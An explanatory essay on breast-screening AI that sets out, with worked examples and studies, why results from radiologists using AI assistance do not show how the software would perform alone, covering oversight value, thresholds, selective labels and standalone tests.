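# Why evidence about AI-assisted work does not show that the AI can work alone: lessons from mammography software

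## How mammograms are read, and three performances that are easily confused

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a radiologist to check. Its longest record is in screening mammography, which X-rays the breasts of women who have no symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, and American clinics took it up quickly once the public insurer paid extra for it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, later found that it did not improve accuracy. Newer programs use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from many example images. They do much better than older CAD on stored mammograms, and health services now have to decide how much of the reading to hand over to them.

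That decision needs evidence about how the software performs without radiologists. A hospital may know that its radiologists do well with the software, but this does not show what would happen if they stopped reading the images. Mammography is a good place to study the difference between assisted reading and the software working alone, because researchers have tested the software on stored images, with readers, in everyday clinics and in randomised trials, and because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that a screening exam missed.

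### The path of a screening exam

A standard exam has four images, two of each breast. The person who interprets them, the reader, is usually a radiologist, though some British services also use trained radiographers. The reader decides whether the woman can wait until the next screening round or needs to come back for further tests, which is known as recall.

In the United States, one reader normally decides whether to recall a woman. Much of Europe uses double reading, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how it works in Norway. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). The median recorded time for this initial reading is 25 seconds. If either radiologist gives a 2 or more, the exam goes to a consensus meeting, which decides on recall. In 2024, 7.2% of exams went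 to a meeting, and more than half of those were dismissed. Overall, 3.2% of women were recalled, and screening found cancer in 0.63%.

Other programmes use arbitration, a further human decision on exams where the readers disagree or where any reader wants a recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five British screening services. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated every proposed recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. So if an AI replaces the second reader, humans still check some of its decisions, and which ones they check depends on the service.

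Double reading takes a great deal of labour and modestly increases the number of cancers found. For the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), an expert panel pooled three studies and estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women than single reading. All three studies used film rather than digital images.

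A woman who is recalled has more images taken and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for the laboratory. In many settings, the additional images are enough to clear a healthy woman. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and the reader missed them; others were too small to see or had not yet formed.

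### Assistance, triage and autonomous use

In its original form, CAD only directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality, and the clinician then judges them. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for manufacturers, covers systems of this kind. Some newer products add a score for how likely cancer is. Both kinds of product only assist, because a reader interprets every exam and is free to disregard the software. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, held that every commercial AI tool for breast imaging should still be an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule.

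In triage, software sorts exams to determine how much human attention each one gets. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, two radiologists read each exam with the highest risk score and one read each of the others, so a person still read every exam. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes other workflows in which the AI clears the lowest-scoring exams with no reader, and some in which it also recalls the highest-scoring women without a human decision. Most of these workflows were simulated on past exams. The FDA's guidance on CAD does not cover software that declares some patients normal without needing a clinician to interpret their images.

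Autonomous use means that the AI's output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. Whether use is autonomous depends more on the case than on the product, since one program can act autonomously on the exams it clears and assist a radiologist with the rest. The label "triage" therefore doesn't establish whether a program is used autonomously, which depends on whether anyone looks at the exams in the lowest group.

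In another arrangement, the most common one in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI replaces the second of two readers. This saves a reading, but one radiologist still examines every woman's images and, in most versions, another person settles disagreements between that radiologist and the AI.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and that 60 of them have breast cancer. The readers reach these decisions:

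| | Recall | No recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Women without cancer | 895 | 9,045 | 9,940 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, here 51 out of 60, or 85%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, here 9,045 out of 9,940, or 91%. The recall rate is the share of all women whom they recall, here 946 out of 10,000, or about 9.5%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 exams, here 5.1.

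Because cancer is rare in a screened population, false alarms far outnumber missed cancers. Missing 15% of cancers means missing nine women with the disease, while a 9% false alarm rate means 895 unnecessary recalls. Only about one in 19 recalled women has cancer.

These figures are close to those in American practice. Lehman and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 91.6% for exams that radiologists read with early CAD. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reported a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 90.2% for 1.8 million digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018, with a recall rate of 10.3% and 5.3 cancers found per 1,000 exams. Norway's programme, which uses consensus meetings, has a recall rate of 3.2% and so strikes a very different balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

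Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. The American registries wait up to 12 months. Kelly and colleagues followed British women for 39 months and included cancers that the next screening round found. By that measure, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, and the first human reader 43.7%. When the study counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the same AI reading the same images had a sensitivity of 91.3%. The second calculation leaves out cancers that the original screening missed, so missing them too does not lower the AI's sensitivity. Sensitivities from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used comparable follow-up.

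Most AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, or operating point, above which an exam is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Even a small change can have a large effect. In a Danish simulation on 257,671 exams, included in a review by Sossavi and colleagues, an AI replaced the second reader at one of two thresholds, 9.57 or 9.71 on a ten-point scale. With the lower threshold, the workflow found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 3.36% of women. With the higher one, it found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. Raising the threshold by 0.14 therefore led to four fewer cancers found and 65 fewer recalls per 10,000 women.

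A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for all thresholds by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUC is convenient for comparing products, but a clinic uses one threshold, and a program with an excellent AUC can still recall far too many women if that threshold is wrong. The FDA therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside any summary of the ROC curve.

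Studies that test replacing a reader with AI often aim to show that the new arrangement is not unacceptably worse than the old. The researchers decide in advance the largest loss they would tolerate, called the noninferiority margin, and claim noninferiority only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss of that size. The smaller the margin, the more reassuring the finding. Kelly and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 10,000 women, a loss of five points on both would mean three more missed cancers and 497 more healthy women recalled. Their AI met the margin for specificity, at 94.3% against 95.2% for the first reader, but it recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

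### The person, the team and the AI alone

Each of these measures can describe three kinds of performance. Unaided performance is the accuracy of a person working without AI. Team performance is the accuracy of a person's final decision when they can see the AI's output. Standalone performance is the accuracy of the AI's own output when no person can change it.

Two differences between them matter:

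- Uplift = team performance − performance of the person without AI
- Oversight value = team performance − standalone performance

Suppose the team found the 51 cancers in the table, and the same readers would have found 48 without the software. The uplift is three cancers, or five percentage points of sensitivity. If the AI alone would have found 45, the oversight value is six cancers, and a clinic that dismissed its reviewers would miss six more. If the AI alone would have found 54, the oversight value is minus three, because the reviewers reject more cancers that the AI flagged than they add. The uplift is three in both cases, so a clinic cannot tell which situation it is in from a study that reports only uplift.

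Oversight value is a net figure. It rises with every correction, where the reviewer fixes an AI error, and falls with every mistaken overrule, where the reviewer rejects a correct output. Oversight can also improve one result while worsening another. If the AI that finds 54 cancers would recall 2,000 healthy women where the team recalls 895, then with the reviewers three fewer cancers are found, but 1,105 women are spared a false alarm. Whether to keep the reviewers then depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against an unnecessary recall, which an accuracy study cannot settle.

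The performance of "the person without AI" is an average over people who differ a good deal. According to the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which cover American exams from 2011 to 2021, 94.3% of radiologists who read tomosynthesis (a mammogram in thin slices) reached the accepted range for sensitivity, but only 72.1% did so for specificity. In countries where two people read each mammogram, the right comparison may be two readers and an arbitrator. Standalone performance is also not always measured on the same task as the team's. The FDA asks makers of CAD to measure how well the device, without a clinician, marks known abnormalities and avoids marking anything else. A mark is not a decision to recall the patient, so such a device has no standalone result to compare with the team's until somebody sets a rule for turning marks into recalls.

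Whether to remove the reviewer depends on oversight value, but most studies of assistance measure uplift because they were designed to show whether the software helps. US rules require the maker of a mammography CAD product to show that it improves readers' performance, and the FDA generally considers a reader without the device the most relevant comparison. In Europe, the July 2026 version of the European Commission panel's guidelines suggests adding AI to double reading and suggests against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, both on evidence of very low certainty. Each of these options keeps a human reader. Four of the 13 studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues did test the AI alone, but the review excluded those results from its pooled analysis because they had no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

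Even when both kinds of result exist for one product, they may not be comparable. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a program that raised radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 in a reader study. Alone, the program did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, but that result came from nine collections of images from other studies, so one cannot subtract it from the first to obtain an oversight value. They also cite a German study of more than a million mammograms that did make the comparison on the same basis. The AI alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but they were less accurate than a workflow in which the AI decided the exams it was confident about and radiologists read the rest. Someone who saw only the workflow's result could easily have concluded that the AI read mammograms better than radiologists.

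## Why the team's result does not reveal how the AI would do alone

Two teams of human readers and an AI can find the same share of cancers even though one team's AI would do worse alone and the other's would do better. Simple algebra shows how much the two AIs' performance alone can differ, and why.

### Three numbers behind the team's sensitivity

Consider only women who have cancer, and an AI that either flags an exam or clears it. Let a be the AI's sensitivity, w the share of its correct flags that the reviewer overrules, and r the share of its misses that the reviewer catches. The team can find a cancer in two ways. Either the AI flags it and the reviewer agrees, which happens in a(1 − w) of cases, or the AI misses it and the reviewer catches it, which happens in (1 − a)r. Therefore:

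- Team sensitivity = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting the AI's own sensitivity, a, leaves what the reviewer contributes:

- Oversight value = (1 − a)r − aw

The first term counts corrections and the second counts mistaken overrules. Here are two invented systems:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| AI's sensitivity (a) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Share of correct flags overruled (w) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of misses caught (r) | 0.75 | 0.32 |
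| Found by the AI and accepted, a(1 − w) | 0.665 | 0.874 |
| Missed by the AI and caught, (1 − a)r | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| Team sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Oversight value | +0.19 | −0.06 |

Both teams find 890 of every 1,000 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.89. In X, the readers catch 225 cancers that the AI missed and reject 35 that it found, so the AI alone would have a sensitivity of 0.70. In Y, the readers catch 16 and reject 76, so the AI alone would have a sensitivity of 0.95.

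Y's readers overrule only 8% of the AI's correct flags and catch 32% of its misses, a share four times as large. But Y's AI makes 19 correct flags for every miss, so the readers lose more cancers than they add. If a is the share of cancers the AI finds, r the share of its misses that readers catch, and w the share of its correct flags that they overrule, readers add sensitivity only when r/w is greater than a/(1 − a). For an AI that finds 70% of cancers, r has to be a little over twice w. At 90% it has to be more than nine times w, and at 95% more than nineteen times.

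False alarms follow the same pattern. Among women without cancer, let f be the AI's false alarm rate, c the share of those false alarms that the reviewer corrects, and v the share of the AI's correct all-clears that the reviewer overrules by recalling the woman. Then:

- Team false alarm rate = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)v
- Oversight value in specificity = fc − (1 − f)v

If an AI flags 20% of healthy women, and the reviewer dismisses 60% of those flags but recalls 1.25% of the healthy women whom the AI cleared, the team's false alarm rate is 9%, so the reviewer has raised specificity from 80% to 91%. That reviewer could work in system Y and, while raising its specificity, lower its sensitivity by six points.

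Researchers at City University London derived an equivalent formula for early CAD. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated the reader and the software as two components of one system, much as engineers analyse a machine with a backup part. In the notation used here, their result is:

- Team miss rate = w + (1 − a)(1 − r − w)

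The last bracket is the reader's chance of missing a cancer that the software missed, minus the chance of missing one that it marked. By this formula, the team's miss rate cannot fall below w, however good the AI becomes, unless the readers change too. In system X, the team would still miss 5% of cancers even with a perfect AI.

Anyone who has the AI's output, the final decision and the true diagnosis for every exam can count a, w and r directly. A study that reports only the team's sensitivity gives one equation with three unknowns.

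### Why the reviewer's rates change

If w and r were fixed traits of a group of readers, a hospital could measure them once and then calculate the result for any AI. They are not fixed, and part of the reason has nothing to do with how readers behave. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with a numerical example. They invented the numbers but considered the orders of magnitude realistic:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
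|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when unmarked | 18% | 90% |

These readers catch 82% of the easy cancers that the software leaves unmarked, but only 10% of the difficult ones. Over the whole trial, they catch 39% of the cancers the software misses. In the clinic, they catch 54% because more of the cancers there are easy, even though their catch rate for each kind is the same as in the trial. The team's miss rate also falls, from 23.5% in the trial to 18.9% in the clinic.

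Suppose that the developers now cut the software's failures on easy cancers by 90%. In the clinic, the share of cancers it leaves unmarked drops from 10.4% to 4.7%. But most of the cancers it still fails to mark are difficult, so readers catch only 20% of them, and the team's miss rate drops only from 18.9% to 18.7%. Someone who followed only the team's results would hardly notice that the software now fails less than half as often.

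Readers may also change their behaviour. Strigini and colleagues expected that people who use a tool for long enough might become complacent or get better at spotting its failures. A reader who relies on the software may miss an unmarked cancer that they would have found without it, so r can be lower than the reader's unaided sensitivity for the same cancers. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) later described apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support.

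In theory, people may scrutinize an AI's output less as the AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to add to an AI's output. Even when the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, the best amount of effort never rises as the AI improves, and with a capable enough AI, the worker does best to spend only the time needed to set up the task. In mammography, readers might adjust slowly. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that cancers are rare and the software misses few of them, so readers may not see enough misses to notice that the software's miss rate has changed.

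The share of correct flags that people reject can change even when the AI stays the same. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 85% of the time and no worker was more accurate without it. Every worker improved after seeing the AI's recommendations, but they improved more when nobody else could see how much they relied on them. When others could see this, about a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI no longer did. The task was not radiology, but a radiologist's decisions are also visible to colleagues.

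How readers respond to the AI's flags also depends on how rare the disease is. Suppose an AI flags 95% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women. In a test set where half the women have cancer, 83% of its flags are correct. In a screened population where 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, only 2.8% are correct. A sensible reader will dismiss flags more readily in the clinic than in the test, and will probably dismiss more of the correct ones too.

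*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a screening service in Aberdeen. The researchers ran a commercial AI on the exams of 10,889 women and hid its output from the two regular readers. Other reviewers then looked at the 1,345 exams that the AI had flagged and routine reading had not recalled. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, so fewer than one in 100 of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

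### When the person and the AI miss the same cancers

Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and a person reading without it misses 15%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. But some cancers are so faint that almost anyone would miss them. If the person misses 60% of the cancers that the AI misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. A service that recalled every woman flagged by either of them would find 98.5% of cancers in the first case and 94% in the second. The person's sensitivity and the AI's are the same in both cases, so testing them separately cannot show how much they gain from working together.

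Strigini and colleagues expressed this overlap as a covariance. The share of cancers that the AI and the person both miss equals the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, across cases, between their chances of missing the cancer. In the example, that share is 0.06 − 0.015, or 0.045. A negative covariance means that one tends to succeed where the other fails. An AI that was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest, but much worse than they are at most others, could therefore be very useful to them, though it would be a poor choice to work alone.

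The evidence on mammograms suggests that the overlap between the readers' misses and the AI's is far from complete. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and found that the AI had marked the correct place in 16 (35%). This is the share of the readers' misses that the AI catches, whereas r is the share of the AI's misses that the readers catch. In the example with a 6% overlap, the AI catches 60% of the person's misses, but the person catches only 40% of the AI's. We cannot calculate r from a sample made up entirely of cancers that readers missed. Radiologists who looked at the earlier images again also classed 19 of the 46 as true negatives, so no reader could have caught them all.

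A study that collects cancers found by either the AI or the human readers gives better evidence. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI was more sensitive to small tumours and those with a spiky outline, and it increased the number of cancers found. It also missed four triple-negative cancers, a type that tends to grow faster, all of which double reading found. The formula for team sensitivity counts every cancer equally, so the oversight value may understate the worth of a reviewer who makes few corrections but mostly catches dangerous tumours.

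Overlap also affects how people should use the AI's advice. If the reader and the AI both respond to the same shadow on the image, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but the reader may count it as an independent second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who make this mistake. They always benefit from the AI's information when it overlaps little with their own. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. A poor team result therefore does not prove that the AI has nothing to offer, because readers may be combining its advice badly with what they already know.

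### A threshold chosen for assistance

All of these rates depend on the AI's operating point, the threshold above which it flags a mammogram. An assistant can have a low threshold because a reader will dismiss many of its false alarms. The AI in the earlier example flags 20% of healthy women, so if nobody checked its flags, it would recall 1,988 of 9,940, compared with 895 with the reviewer. No screening service would accept 1,988 recalls. The service would have to raise the threshold before letting the AI decide, and the AI would then find fewer cancers than it did in the assisted study.

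The opposite problem can arise when an AI replaces one of two readers. *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm* (Dembrower, Salim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to set the AI's threshold, using past exams from Stockholm. Two radiologists together had found 78.6% of the cancers and flagged 6.1% of the exams.

| Radiologist plus AI, with the threshold set so that | Sensitivity | Exams flagged |
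|---|---|---|
| the AI alone matches one radiologist's sensitivity | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| the pair matches two radiologists' sensitivity | 78.6% | 7.0% |

The second setting looks much more attractive because the pair finds as many cancers as two radiologists and flags only slightly more exams. But this setting uses a stricter threshold, at which the AI alone must find fewer cancers than a single radiologist. If a hospital took the pair's 78.6% as evidence about the AI and removed the remaining radiologist, it would be using a setting that only makes sense with a radiologist present.

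Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and a human operator who watch the same process through noisy and partly correlated signals, as in a cockpit or a power plant. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm its best balance of detections and false alarms. In the model, that threshold did not give the best performance for the alarm and the operator together, so a threshold tuned for the pair will generally not be the best one for the alarm alone.

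In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues chose among the AI's four preset thresholds according to the task. To flag exams in which both readers might have missed cancer, they used the second strictest. For the main simulation, in which the AI replaced the second reader when neither it nor the first reader recommended recall, they used a more sensitive one. A threshold may become unsuitable even if the task stays the same. At the threshold used for extra flags, the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The researchers suggested that natural variation or a software change in the mammography machines might explain the difference.

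### Outcomes that nobody observes

Calculating w requires knowing which of the flags that readers dismissed were correct. In screening, the same readers decide whether to recall a woman for the further tests that would settle the matter. If they do not recall her, a cancer on her mammogram is found only if it later causes symptoms or another screen detects it.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes people can see. Bail hearings are a common example, because a court learns whether a defendant would offend on release only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and the closely related problem of verification bias in medicine to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Verification bias arises when only some patients get the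 test that establishes the diagnosis and researchers estimate accuracy from those patients alone.

The bias can favour the human reviewer. If researchers count as cancers only those that the team found, the team's sensitivity is 100% by definition. Every cancer that the AI flagged and the reviewer dismissed counts as a false alarm, so w is zero, the oversight value in sensitivity can never be negative, and System Y's readers would appear only to help.

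In Aberdeen, the reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's 1,345 extra flags. Some of the women whose flags they dismissed may have had cancer. De Vries and colleagues could not give the true sensitivity of either the readers or the AI because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was not complete. Even three years may be too short to settle every case. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study of high-scoring exams that both readers had cleared, counted an exam as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

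Reviewers do not dismiss flags at random, so we cannot assume that the dismissed flags were correct as often as the ones they acted on. In just over half of the dismissals, reviewers had compared the exam with earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. If the 20% cancer rate among women recalled after the extra review in Aberdeen also applied to the 1,290 dismissed flags, there would be 258 more cancers, over twice the 117 found in the entire study.

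*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses cases where the person deciding has information that the algorithm lacks. Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the algorithm's performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what that outcome is. A mammogram reader who dismisses a flag after looking at old images that are not in the data breaks that assumption.

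### What randomising the advice can show

A randomised trial can get around part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) consider a design that randomises, for each case, whether a person sees the AI's advice. The person always makes the decision, and the researchers record the AI's output whether or not the person sees it. They developed the method for a trial of risk scores in bail hearings, where the outcome can be observed after a decision to release. In screening, it can be observed after a decision to recall, so recall takes the place of release in the argument below.

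Suppose that each group contains 10,000 women, and ignore chance differences between the groups:

| | Recalled, cancer | Recalled, no cancer | Not recalled, truth unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice hidden:** AI flags | 40 | 260 | 200 | 500 |
| **Advice hidden:** AI clears | 10 | 540 | 8,950 | 9,500 |
| **Advice shown:** AI flags | 46 | 244 | 210 | 500 |
| **Advice shown:** AI clears | 8 | 456 | 9,036 | 9,500 |

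The readers found 50 cancers without the AI's advice and 54 with it. Nobody knows how many cancers either group missed, so the trial cannot give the sensitivity of either. But randomisation makes the total number of cancers about the same in both groups, so the team, which found four more, probably missed about four fewer. False alarms were counted directly, and fell from 800 to 700 with the advice. The trial therefore estimates the difference between the person alone and the team for both kinds of error.

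For the AI alone the same trick fails, because there is no group in which the AI decided. On its own it would recall exactly the 500 women it flagged, so everything depends on how many of them have cancer. The data set two limits:

- At least 46 have cancer, because the readers who saw the advice confirmed that many.
- At most 240 have cancer, because the readers who did not see the advice recalled 260 flagged women who turned out to be healthy.

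Each limit comes from whichever group gives the tighter one. With only the group that saw the advice, the upper limit would be 256.

The AI alone would thus find between 46 and 240 cancers, compared with the team's 54. The oversight value in cancers found is therefore between plus 8 and minus 186, so the trial does not show whether the reviewers help find cancers. It does show that the AI alone would cause fewer false alarms, between 260 and 454 compared with the team's 700.

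Whether the AI alone is better depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. At worst, it misses eight more cancers than the team and gives 246 fewer women a false alarm. Someone who considers a missed cancer as bad as 30 false alarms or fewer can conclude that the AI alone is better, even in this worst case. At 31 or more, the AI could be better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation to find the range of weights for which the data favour one arrangement.

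The method works only if chance decides which cases get the advice, at least among cases with the same recorded characteristics, and every case has some probability of being in either group. A randomised trial guarantees both. The advice must also affect the outcome only through the person's decision. This is a reasonable assumption in screening, since showing a radiologist a score does not change whether the woman has cancer. Advice on one case must not influence decisions on others, which is harder to ensure in a reading room, because a radiologist who has seen the AI mark a subtle pattern may look for it in the next exam, with or without advice. When the method is applied to screening, the tests after a recall must also reveal whether the woman has cancer.

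The method's limits remain valid even if readers base their decisions on unrecorded information, such as old images or a hunch. Researchers can also calculate limits for an AI that was not used in the trial, as long as they can run it on the same exams.

The limits on the oversight value are tight when people mostly follow the AI, because few flags then go unchecked. In screening they are usually wide, since even a modest number of dismissed flags exceeds the number of cancers. Outside knowledge can narrow them. Suppose that long follow-up of similar women indicates 75 cancers per 10,000. Readers who did not see the AI's advice found ten cancers among the exams it cleared, so the AI could have flagged at most 65. The oversight value then lies between plus 8 and minus 11 cancers. This range is far smaller, but the human review could still be either worth keeping or doing net harm. Only the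 diagnoses of the women whose flags the readers dismissed could narrow the range further.

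## Tests of the AI alone on stored images and in silent running

For mammograms that are a few years old, follow-up has supplied many of those missing diagnoses. Researchers can run an AI on an archive of these exams, using a threshold they fixed beforehand, and check its flags against biopsy results and follow-up records. They can then compare its accuracy with that of the readers' original decisions.

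Such a test measures standalone performance directly. But the readers in the comparison worked without AI, so it gives neither uplift nor oversight value.

### Counting a marked cancer as a found one

Early CAD only put marks on an image, so researchers tested how many missed cancers it marked. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities, along with the woman's previous mammogram for 427 of them. In hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of the earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists reviewed these 286 blind and judged that 115 warranted recall. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%. Burhenne concluded that CAD could have cut the radiologists' misses by 77% without more recalls.

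The evidence on recalls came from 14 radiologists, who recalled 8.3% of women before CAD was installed and 7.6% afterwards. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because we would also expect no rise in recalls if the radiologists dismissed nearly every mark, in which case they would have found few extra cancers.

Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, turned a similar count into a forecast. Three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that the original readers had called normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the woman's cancer diagnosis. From their opinions, the researchers estimated that 123 had warranted further tests, and that the software would have identified 80 of these. They then calculated:

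- Sensitivity without CAD = 377 / (377 + 123) = 75.4%
- Sensitivity with CAD = (377 + 80) / (377 + 123) = 91.4%

The second figure is 21.2% higher than the first, so Brem and colleagues projected 21,200 additional cancers for every 100,000 that radiologists find without CAD.

No radiologist's response to a mark enters this calculation. It counts all 80 marked cancers as found, which assumes that a radiologist would have acted on every one of those marks. The forecast changes a good deal if they act on fewer:

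| Share of the 80 marks that radiologists act on | Sensitivity with CAD | Gain over no CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.4% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 83.4% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 75.4% | 0% |

The calculation also assumes that radiologists with CAD still find all 377 cancers they found without it. If relying on the software made them miss 19 of those (5%), that would almost offset the extra cancers they would find by acting on a quarter of the marks.

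How often a radiologist would act on a mark depends partly on why they missed the cancer. In *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography* (Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues, 2001), two experienced radiologists suggested likely reasons for each missed cancer from the collection of 1,083. They most often cited dense breast tissue for specks of calcium and distraction by another lesion for masses. A mark could well help a reader who never noticed the spot, but it would help less if the reader had seen the spot and judged it harmless. The two radiologists could only guess which had happened. Early CAD also made many false marks, as Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, so readers had good reason to dismiss most marks.

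The Radiological Society of North America made the same assumption in the headline of a press release, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004). In the study being announced, researchers ran CAD on old mammograms, and the software marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed.

### Google's AI on 115,973 British exams

Modern systems score the whole exam, so researchers can count their false alarms as well as the cancers they detect. For their study of Google's system, Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women from each of the five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. They replaced any woman whose images had helped to train or test the AI. Because local records miss some interval cancers, they added known cases until each service's sample matched its officially reported rate. They used other exams to set a separate threshold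 for each service.

The final sample of 115,973 women included 2,001 with cancer. The original screening had found 876 of these cancers, 336 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 789. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, so it flagged about 208 more cancers. It also had a slightly lower specificity and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer.

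About 800 of the AI's 1,082 correct flags were on cancers that the original screening also found. The other 282 or so were on exams of women whose cancer was diagnosed months or years later. Counting these as finds assumes that a flag would have led to a diagnosis, which is a milder form of the assumption behind the CAD forecasts. If the AI had been in use, the women would have gone to an assessment clinic, where clinicians might have found nothing yet or looked in the wrong place. Among the interval cancers that the AI flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in only 58.1%.

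An American hospital's records show a larger gap between flagging an exam and locating the cancer. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied 18 exams that preceded an interval cancer. The AI rated 10 of them as intermediate or elevated risk, but it marked the cancer in only three of those 10. In the other seven, it marked a different part of the breast.

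A service that wants to remove all its readers has to compare the AI with double reading and arbitration. The British services recalled 4.0% of women after both steps. The AI would have recalled 6.5%, about 250 more women per 10,000. It was more sensitive than the final human decision too, and its specificity was still within the study's five-point margin.

The AI did best on women attending for the first time. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and flagged slightly more cancers. At later screens it flagged more cancers than the readers but also recalled more women. This is likely because readers can compare a later exam with earlier ones, while the AI used only the four current images.

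Kelly and colleagues also simulated using the AI as the second reader and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on a service's arbitration rule. But old records cannot show how arbitrators would have responded to the AI's flags, and the researchers tested that in a separate experiment.

### Why the ranking can hold while the threshold fails

In silent running, the AI reads live cases, but the people making the decisions can't see its output. Kelly and colleagues did this between November 2023 and February 2024 at 12 London sites in two of the five services, and analysed 9,266 exams. The AI usually finished within about 20 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading typically came two days later. But with the thresholds from the stored exams, the AI flagged far too many women for recall, so the researchers raised the thresholds after about two weeks.

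| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC, calculated per breast, was still 0.98 both in silent running and on the stored exams when both had the same three-month follow-up. This is possible because AUC depends only on how the AI ranks exams, not on the threshold.

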